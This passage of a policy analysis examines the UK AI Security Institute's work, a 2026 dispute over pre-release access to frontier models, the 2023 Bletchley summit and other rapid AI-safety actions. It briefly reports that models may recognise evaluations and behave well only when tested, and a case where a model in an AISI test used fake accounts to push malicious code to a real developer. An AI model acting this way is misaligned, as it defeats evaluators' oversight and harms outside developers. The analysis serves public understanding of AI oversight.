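The New York Times describes AISI's work as a "blueprint" for others, and lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries and say that Britain often helped. Australia is the clearest example. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who called the British institute a template for others, helped to organise the visit. Australia opened its own centre in 2026.

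Other governments' imitation of AISI is good evidence that it influenced them, and weaker evidence that its testing works. Copying an institution takes money and staff time, so it is a stronger endorsement than praise. But governments can copy a body because it looks impressive, or because they too want to be seen acting on AI. Several of them were also reacting to the same new models and might have set up a testing team without a British example.

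Few of AISI's imitators have comparable resources. In May 2026, AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was smaller and was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British sum appears to cover several years, but even spread over ten, it would give AISI nearly five times as much per year. Most of the companies AISI tests are American, so the country with the most authority over them was spending much less on testing them.

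### What AISI cannot see or do

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release if the tests go badly. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treat these as separate gaps, since a government could have the right to examine a model without the right to block its release. At present, AISI can tell a company what is wrong and warn ministers, but the company decides how to respond.

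Its researchers also receive no information about how companies train the leading models, so they can only test the finished models from the outside. This is a serious problem if a model can recognise a test, because it might then behave well only because it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that a model's actions in one AISI test reached a real outside developer. It also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

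Recruitment remains difficult too. Below the most senior level, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for frontier AI. Many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some of them call a "tour of duty".

Other critics worry about whose interests AISI serves. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, AI Now, a research institute often critical of large technology companies, saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. A government that wants to use these systems may not welcome every finding about their weaknesses.

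The institute's founders have also stayed close to the companies. Matt Clifford helped design the Taskforce in 2023. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that he had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Her complaint of "a clear conflict of interest" concerned ARIA and is not evidence that anyone at AISI has softened a finding. But close relationships helped AISI gain access quickly, and a body that depends on them has to work harder to show that it is independent.

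Nobody has proved that AISI's testing prevented a harm, which is the most important gap in the record. This would be hard to prove even if the testing had prevented several. Someone would have to show that a criminal would have found the same weakness, that the company would not have fixed it in time without AISI, and that the criminal would then have succeeded. Safety inspectors in other industries face the same difficulty, but they can often compare accident rates before and after inspections begin. Frontier models change so much from year to year that a similar comparison would mean little. The lack of proof is not a sign that AISI has failed, but it limits how much credit anyone can give it.

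### The access dispute of 2026

Companies had never given AISI complete voluntary access to their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, because refusal would break the agreement companies had made at the Bletchley Park summit.

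In 2026 the American government became an obstacle too. In June it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times). Similar American organisations received it. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. People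 in Britain began to fear that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington" (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham and President Trump met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report on 25 September.

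A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason makes some sense, since a model that can find unknown security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it did not stop AISI from publishing its findings on Mythos within six days in April.

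Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 suggests that it went along with the request, but it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company told Kelly whether it would comply (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Their silence is understandable, because the White House had shown in June that it could block their exports, but it meant that the British public could not tell which models AISI had seen.

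The White House then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without offending the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. On 13 October, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with AISI, at a hearing described in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

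Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reported reversal. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models launched 19 days before the reversal. If AISI had not seen those three models before 22 September, the reversal came too late for it to test them before release. The delay was long enough for AISI to miss at least one important model, though a few weeks is a short time in diplomacy.

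### Could a British law have helped?

The dispute exposed a weakness in AISI, which ministers had set up without legislation. They had since become less eager to legislate. In March 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the government was clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When another parliamentary question in July asked directly about statutory powers, Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave much the same answer in October (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

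Under regulation at the point of use, each industry's regulator deals with AI in that industry, so the medicines regulator might examine a medical tool. This is sensible for most products but does little for AISI, whose main task is to examine a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. The government had not chosen an intervention by 23 September 2026, the day after the launch of Opus 5.5, when the AI minister Narayan (2026) told Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

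Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, so it could have passed a law that gave it some power over American companies. The law might, for example, have required any company offering a frontier model to British customers to let AISI test it first, and fined those that refused. Companies with British offices and customers would have had a reason to comply. Such a law would have been most useful in 2024, when developers were withholding models for their own reasons.

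A legal duty would probably have helped somewhat in September 2026 too. The White House reportedly made a request, and a company can more easily turn down a request if it can point to a legal duty. Washington would also have had to ask American firms to break an ally's law, which is more awkward than asking them to withdraw a favour. But the companies might have chosen to delay their British launches instead, and British businesses would then have got new models late because of the dispute.

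A formal American export ban would have made the law ineffective. During the June restrictions, a company that gave Mythos 5 to British officials would have risked punishment in the US, where it keeps most of its staff and computers. Britain also could not have threatened to keep the model off its market, because the American government had already blocked it there. A law about British sales would not apply to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic offered that model only to organisations in the US.

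Starting without a law therefore left AISI with no protection against reluctant companies and somewhat less protection against informal pressure from Washington. The lack of a law made little difference to the danger of an export ban, which only an agreement with the US could reduce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson. They suggest that AISI rely less on early access, help British testing firms grow, and concentrate on research topics that others neglect, such as ways to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. That would make AISI less vulnerable, but it could not replace AISI's test in April of a model that almost nobody else outside the US could examine.

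### The directors' letter of November 2026

By the end of November AISI had regained permission to see new models, and its directors had warned the prime minister in a letter dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI might one day build more capable AI without any human involvement.

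The directors believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

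This is strong evidence of AISI's influence within the British government. A prime minister quoted its specialists at length to explain a change of policy, little more than three years after its parent department had only one frontier AI researcher. The letter was probably not the only cause of that change. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and told MPs that even people in the industry were becoming worried and wanted governments to intervene. AISI's directors may have given him the authority to say publicly what others had already told him.

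The government responded by giving AISI more work. Ministers said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and that Burnham would open AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share could be modest because the money covers so much.

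One of Burnham's four principles for an international agreement was independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside the companies. Byrne doubted that the companies would accept the principles, and told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. The government has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but they can still refuse under British law.

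## What did the 2023 AI Safety Summit achieve, and what did its short timetable cost?

At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers and officials from more than two dozen countries, including the US and China, met the heads of the leading AI companies. Sunak launched AISI as the meeting ended. He could build AISI with British money and staff, but the summit could produce only what its guests would agree to, and he had announced it before he knew who would come.

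The guests agreed to more than many observers expected, though mostly in vague terms. They also started a regular scientific report on AI risks and a series of further summits, both of which outlasted Sunak's government. Haste probably made the testing agreement vaguer and the guest list less international. But most of what critics disliked came from deliberate decisions that the organisers would probably have made even with a year to prepare.

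### Twenty-one weeks or ten?

| Date in 2023 | Step | Days before the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit for "this autumn", without a date or venue | 147 |
| 24 August | The government names Bletchley Park and the dates | 69 |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives | 58 |
| 25 October | The government publishes a discussion paper on the abilities and risks of frontier AI | 7 |
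| 27 October | The government publishes a guide to safety practices, and seven companies publish their safety policies | 5 |
| 1 November | Countries agree to the Bletchley Declaration | 0 |
| 2 November | Governments and companies agree on testing, and countries back a scientific report | |

On the first day, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, called it "remarkable" to have pulled off so much in the ten weeks since the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. Sunak had announced the summit 21 weeks before it opened. Clifford himself had worked on it for ten weeks, roughly the time since 24 August, when the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* mentioned that he and Jonathan Black had recently been appointed to lead the negotiations. The negotiations were therefore very quick, but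 anyone who wanted to influence the agenda had known about the summit since June.

The organisers narrowed the summit's subject that summer. In the June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, UK ministers promised to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". By August the wording was "especially at the frontier", and three of the five September objectives named frontier AI. Later that month, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the UN General Assembly that the summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines" (LBC, *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, 2023).

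The hardest question about the guest list was whether to invite China. In June the government had stressed the importance of "likeminded allies", which did not suggest an invitation to Beijing. But Clifford told the policy podcast ChinaTalk in March 2024 that the government had decided early on that a global conversation without China would not be credible. The decision was unpopular with some members of Sunak's own party, and UKTN's *AI Safety Summit* reports that stories that year about Chinese espionage in the British government made the argument fiercer. It was also unclear whether China would accept.

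Clifford and some colleagues went to Beijing and found officials and companies more willing to talk than they had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, they saw a presentation on models that might copy themselves and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford noticed that the dangers listed closely resembled those an effective altruist might post online, though he didn't know whether one list had influenced the other. The shared vocabulary must have saved the negotiators some of their ten weeks, because they did not have to explain to each other what a frontier risk was.

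The organisers also kept the declaration modest. Clifford said they had expected from the outset, and had said publicly, that the part of the summit meant to include everyone would be "thin". They planned to do more with Western governments. Britain announced the declaration at the start of the first day, so officials must have settled the wording before most ministers met. The organisers also had to put up more than ten temporary structures in the grounds, according to FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit*, and turn the stadium in Milton Keynes into an accreditation centre.

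### What did the signers agree to?

The European Union and 28 countries, including the US, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI poses both short-term and longer-term risks and that the people who build powerful systems are responsible for making them safe. They also agreed to work together on identifying and reducing the risks, a commitment a government could meet by sending someone to the next meeting. The declaration set no limits on what anyone could build, gave no deadlines and had no legal force.

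The testing agreement of 2 November was a promise made by a smaller group. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government issued as host, attributes it to "a number of countries" and the companies developing frontier AI. The countries committed to developing state-led testing and safety research, "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models. Nobody defined "appropriate", so a company could arguably have kept this promise by letting a consultant of its choice run a few tests on one new model.

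Sunak presented the testing agreement as the summit's main result, but TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) pointed out that three of the companies had already promised in June to give Britain early access to their models. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added or say whether governments would get the models' weights. This vagueness became a problem later, when developers withheld models from AISI.

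Developers made more useful promises just before the summit. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did. These policies were voluntary too, but anyone could read them, compare them and complain when a company broke its own rules. They are also the best evidence that the fixed date helped. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that bureaucracies need deadlines to act, and that big technology companies are as bureaucratic as governments. But the summit doesn't deserve all the credit, because Anthropic had already published its main policy in September.

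The scientific report came closest to being a new international institution. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to chair the writing group, with guidance from an advisory panel from the participating countries. The report would summarise existing research on what frontier AI could do and what could go wrong, without recommending policies. Every country at the summit welcomed the idea. Each only had to find an expert for the panel, and governments that disliked regulation did not have to worry about policy recommendations.

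Finally, South Korea agreed to co-host a small online summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later.

The participants also put off eight bolder matters, which the chair's summary lists for later summits. Several participants thought that the companies' voluntary promises would eventually need to become law. Others suggested that governments might require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, test models early in training as well as afterwards, or set standards for how often a system could fail or surprise its makers. Someone proposed an infallible off-switch for any AI that helps to run critical infrastructure. The group also discussed open-source models, interference in elections, and how to share AI's benefits fairly. Almost all the measures that would have constrained developers were left on this list rather than included in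 the texts that countries signed.

### Did anyone still call it a success later?

The first reviews were good. A week after the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". Two weeks earlier, Gill wrote, the package of announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He also thought the summit could easily have gone wrong, because the organisers had arranged it quickly and confirmed key delegates very late. He thought other governments had humoured Britain's wish to lead as much as embraced it, and he doubted they would do so again.

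The Spectator's *Sunak’s Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023), published on 3 November under nearly the same headline, recalled that people had sneered beforehand about whether anyone would turn up. Even Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and is outspoken about the danger of human extinction, told TIME that Britain had done "something really phenomenal", though he added that a summit lays groundwork and does not make policy.

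But all of this praise came soon after the summit. It shows that the organisers met modest goals under difficult conditions: the guests came, they signed a declaration, and China's presence did not make the summit fail. In November 2023 nobody could know whether companies would submit their models for testing or whether Bengio would finish the report.

Later credit is much scarcer. The clearest example came in February 2025, when *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) listed the Bletchley Declaration, Bengio's report and a set of company commitments from Seoul among the summits' early achievements. It appeared fifteen months after the summit, which is late enough to count as later credit. Its authors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it, including Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. They also attribute the achievements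 partly to the summits' regular schedule, which is nearly the opposite of crediting a rush.

By late 2026, others were giving the summit little credit by name. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies to sign a new declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists earlier efforts that had "laid the groundwork", from a G7 process begun in Hiroshima to a UN Security Council meeting that September. The list includes the Seoul commitments but not the Bletchley Declaration. When Burnham praised Sunak three weeks later, it was for creating AISI.

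The omission is a little unfair, because the Seoul summit would not have happened without Bletchley. It also suggests that people remember specific commitments more than general statements. The companies' commitments at Seoul were definite enough to hold them to, whereas the Bletchley declaration mostly recorded that governments were worried.

### Was haste to blame for the summit's faults?

More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. They objected that it concentrated on speculative future dangers while AI was already harming people, and that big technology companies dominated it while workers were shut out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, also objected to the term "frontier AI". It argued that there was no agreed way to tell which models counted, and that a summit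 that ignored other systems would ignore strong evidence of existing harm.

The dates suggest that the organisers chose the narrow agenda. They narrowed it between June and September, when they still had time for a broader one, and seem to have broadened it in the last few weeks. Amba Kak of AI Now told TIME that the summit appeared to have added nearer-term risks late in the process, which she welcomed. The short timetable may still have made a narrow agenda more attractive, because governments that disagree about labour law and free speech can more easily agree, in ten weeks, that nobody should use AI to build a biological weapon.

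In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (9 November 2023), ministers replied that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Governments can do both in principle, but a prime minister's attention is limited, and a summit mainly serves to direct it. Martin, who liked the summit, had a similar worry. He recalled that governments once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while criminals made good money from ordinary software flaws. Whether the narrow agenda was a mistake therefore depends on how likely one thinks the extreme dangers are, and more preparation would not have settled that.

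The complaints about who was admitted are more mixed. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, asked TIME why a supposedly global conversation included mostly American and British civil society groups. Marda added that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room. Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, was one of very few academics at the summit itself. Half of the industry representatives came from the US, by UKTN's count.

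The government replied that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK hosted some of the discussions, and Margetts described many fringe events that drew a huge range of people. This is a fair answer to British trade unions that felt nobody had listened, but not to those that wanted a seat at the summit. It also doesn't answer Marda's complaint that the British and Americans already had too large a share of the conversation.

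The short timetable probably made it harder for civil society groups from poorer countries to attend. The government announced the date only ten weeks ahead, and a small organisation in India or Kenya needs more notice than one in London to arrange money, a visa and a flight. But the organisers also wanted a small meeting. Their summary puts attendance at about 150 representatives, and press estimates are nearer 100. With so few seats to divide among governments, companies and everyone else, civil society would have had a small delegation however long the preparation took. With more notice, more of those seats might have gone to people from poorer countries.

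Journalists had even less access. UKTN's reporter spent the summit in a media centre in a separate building, and security staff or the police might challenge reporters who left it without permission and a government chaperone. Computer Weekly confirmed that the roundtables were off-limits, though their chairs gave public feedback afterwards and the government published summaries of the first day. Keeping the talks private was plainly a choice. Diplomats usually do this, partly so that they can change their minds without embarrassment, and they would have done it even with a year to prepare. The public therefore had to rely on official summaries to learn what some of the world's most powerful companies had told governments.

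The lack of enforcement is the most serious fault, and it too was mostly deliberate. Governments did not try to agree on binding rules at Bletchley. A week beforehand, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment from the international affairs think tank, told readers to expect no new regulatory framework but perhaps an important first step. Sunak opposed early regulation in Britain, so he was unlikely to press other countries to accept it.

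More time would have helped only if the participants had wanted to bargain. The Council of Europe was already negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI when the summit met, and did not open it for signature until September 2024. China was not part of those negotiations. A binding agreement at Bletchley would have needed years, a smaller group of countries, or both.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been the easy case, because anyone can agree that a new technology matters but setting limits is hard. Clifford thought this was fair, and defended the thin declaration as a way to start a conversation between governments that distrusted one another.

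The short timetable did, however, do some harm to the testing agreement. The Taskforce was still negotiating access to models days before the summit, so Sunak had to announce a deal with unfinished terms. That is probably why he could not say how it differed from June's promise. If the summit had met in the spring of 2024, AISI would have begun testing models and would have known what to ask for. The agreement would still have been voluntary, but it could have specified which models would be tested, how long before release, and with what kind of access.

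However, waiting might have meant no summit at all. Martin argued that the alternative to Bletchley was "not a better summit", since Britain had not won a competition to host it. No other government had offered to do the job more slowly and thoroughly. This is a good response to critics who compare the summit with an ideal one, but it is weaker against those who think Britain could have held its own summit a few months later.

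### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The scientific report has lasted best. Six months was too short for a full study, so Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, just before the summit in Seoul. The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, took until January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, after the British and American governments in office when the project began had both lost power.

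The report's effects are harder to identify. It gives officials from many countries a common account of the evidence, which they can cite without relying on a company or the US government. But it deliberately makes no recommendations, so nobody can trace a law to one.

The summits have changed more, though the first follow-up kept close to the original purpose. Britain and South Korea co-hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents it as building on Bletchley's legacy. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This went well beyond anything in the Bletchley texts, although it was still voluntary and each company set its own limit.

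France, the next host, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi a year later, gave more attention to development and to who gets access to the technology. The word "safety" had gone from the title within fifteen months of Bletchley. Some of the critics of 2023 had asked for roughly this broader agenda, and for hosts outside the English-speaking world. People who had valued Bletchley for its attention to extreme risks lost the only summit devoted to those risks.

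These meetings also offer a rough test of what speed achieved in 2023. Clifford thinks China signed because of the timing. He told ChinaTalk that in November 2023 American export controls on chips seemed to be working and China felt very far behind, which gave it a reason to join in. He said China had regained its confidence by the following March, and he doubted that a summit in May would have got even the thin declaration, though he allowed that he might be too pessimistic.

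A summit took place in Seoul that May. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. That fits Clifford's guess, though the Seoul statement went further than Bletchley's, so China may have objected to the content rather than the timing. The Paris summit in February 2025 fits less well, because China signed the closing statement at a time when its AI companies were more confident than ever. The US and Britain refused to sign. A new American administration had taken office three weeks earlier and was openly impatient with talk of safety.

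There may well have been a short period in which both powers would sign the same document about AI risk, but it ended at least partly because of an American election, which nobody in Clifford's position could have counted on. Sunak believed that time was limited, according to Clifford, and later events fit that belief. France had far longer to prepare its summit than Britain did and still ended up with less agreement among the countries that matter most, though the extra months did not cause that failure.

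### The Paris Call and Britain's next attempt

Safety returned to the top of the diplomatic agenda in the autumn of 2026 with the Paris Call, which demands more than the Bletchley Declaration and addresses some of the issues participants had put off in 2023. According to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments accept that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signers also plan to share information about serious incidents, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and protect whistleblowers.

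Some of the old weaknesses remain. Developers agree to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which repeats the vaguest word in the 2023 agreement. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Paris Call also has fewer signatures. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments, including Britain's, and nine companies. Stanciuc counted six countries, without Britain, and ten companies. Neither count includes the US, China, Google or Meta, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion. The US and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration, and Google and Meta had published safety policies before that summit. Macron may have lost some signatures because his terms were more demanding, although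 relations between the governments had also changed a great deal.

Burnham hopes to try again by using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 has one advantage over the Paris Call because the US and China are both members, so Britain does not have to decide whether to invite them.

Researchers at Chatham House have become less hopeful about summits since 2023. In March 2026 Chatham House (2026) argued that the main players' aims were too far apart for "better-designed summits" to fix. The US and China were each seeking national advantage, private investment far exceeded what governments could spend, and allies disagreed about basic facts. On this view, rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, such as a financial failure or the loss of control over an AI system, and the opportunity it creates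 could be narrow. That October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommended that Britain help countries other than the two leading powers cooperate. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain had a chance to lead on global guardrails through the G20, but only if the US and China joined.

Sunak got the United States and China to sign the summit's declaration within 21 weeks because he asked for very little. Burnham also wants independent verification, which American companies and the Chinese state both have reasons to resist. A G20 presidency lasts a year, so he has more than twice as long as Sunak did to persuade them.

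## What became of other fast actions on AI safety?

AISI and the Bletchley summit are well known partly because people praise them. Judging speed by those two alone would be selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they succeeded or failed and then inferring a cause from them. This section instead covers seven public actions that governments, nonprofits, companies or groups of campaigners took to reduce risks from advanced AI and completed within about six months, whatever the result. Completing an action means publishing the letter, signing the order or winning the vote, though most of these people hoped that something much larger would follow.

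The list is illustrative. It consists of seven famous actions, all American, and would not include a hurried project that collapsed before anyone noticed. The share of the seven that succeeded is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often fast actions succeed.

### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, so FLI probably settled the final text in about a week. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that FLI wanted less than many people assumed, and was not seeking to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder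 Steve Wozniak. A few of the early signatures were fake, and FLI held back new names while it checked them.

No laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. His account is believable because FLI had no means of making anyone comply, although people often lower their targets after missing them.

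The letter did better at changing what people were willing to say. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), it helped normalize expressing deep fears about AI, and voters began telling pollsters that they were worried. FLI overstated the letter's effect in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) by claiming that it "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", since ChatGPT had started much of that conversation four months earlier. *Timeline of AI safety* gives the letter a smaller role, as the first in a series of calls for a pause.

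On the letter's anniversary, 22 March 2024, Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had "sparked a global debate" (Aguirre 2024). This just meets the one-year standard for later credit, but the credit comes from an organiser.

By late 2026 some of the people FLI had hoped to restrain were making similar arguments. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI now supports international work on "when and how development should slow or stop". This makes FLI look far-sighted, but it is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. The companies attribute their change of mind to what their newest models can do, and they might well have reached the same view without the 2023 letter.

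On 30 May 2023, ten weeks after FLI's letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work FLI had wanted to pause. The company heads could sign because the statement didn't commit them to any specific action. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had deliberately left out remedies, on which the signatories would have disagreed.

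The centre mainly wanted experts who privately worried about extinction to see how many others shared that worry. The list of signatories nearly achieved that by itself. Critics objected that the statement drew attention away from existing harms and advertised the power of the companies' products. Both objections have some force, but neither means that the statement failed to do what the centre wanted.

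Sunak quoted the sentence within five months, in the speech of 26 October 2023 that announced AISI, which is a good sign of its reach. But he had already raised the risks with the three chief executives on 24 May, six days before the centre published it, so the sentence did not start British policy. It probably made it easier for politicians to say publicly what some already believed.

It is less clear that governments have made extinction risk a global priority, since they spend far more on nuclear weapons and public health than on testing AI models. But the subject is no longer embarrassing to discuss. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

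### Promises and an order from the White House

The Biden administration moved about as fast as Sunak's government in 2023. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, seven companies voluntarily committed to test models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, to protect model weights from theft, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The same seven companies published safety policies in October, before the Bletchley summit, so British officials were asking them to spell out promises they had already made in Washington.

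The administration got the quick public promises it wanted from companies while Congress decided whether to legislate. It is hard to tell whether the companies kept them, because no agency was responsible for checking and several of the promises were vague. For instance, a company could keep a promise to invest in security and still leave its model weights badly protected. More companies joined later, but the commitments were no easier to enforce.

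In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His administration had not explained how it would monitor the pact. Trump therefore reused the voluntary approach of Biden's 2023 commitments, along with its main weakness, despite the change of party. This is only weak evidence in favor of Biden's commitments, since a president who wants to avoid regulating would also ask for voluntary promises.

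Biden's staff said in July 2023 that they were also preparing an executive order, which a president can issue without a vote in Congress. Biden signed it on 30 October, fourteen weeks later and two days before the Bletchley summit. Unlike the commitments, part of the order was binding. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share their safety test results. The order also gave dozens of federal agencies tasks and deadlines on subjects from biological weapons to the government's own use of AI.

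Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The revocation also ended the reporting duty.

Biden's order was vulnerable because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, however long the order took to draft. But his staff chose an order partly because it was quick, since a law needed votes in a divided Congress and might never have passed. Revoking the order did not undo everything that agencies had done under it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had published guidance on managing AI risks, which companies could continue to use. NIST also housed a new institute, which remained after the order was revoked.

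### An American institute with three names

The US announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before Sunak launched the British one. The Commerce Department named the institute's first director about three months later, in February 2024. In August 2024, nearly ten months after the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their models before and after release.

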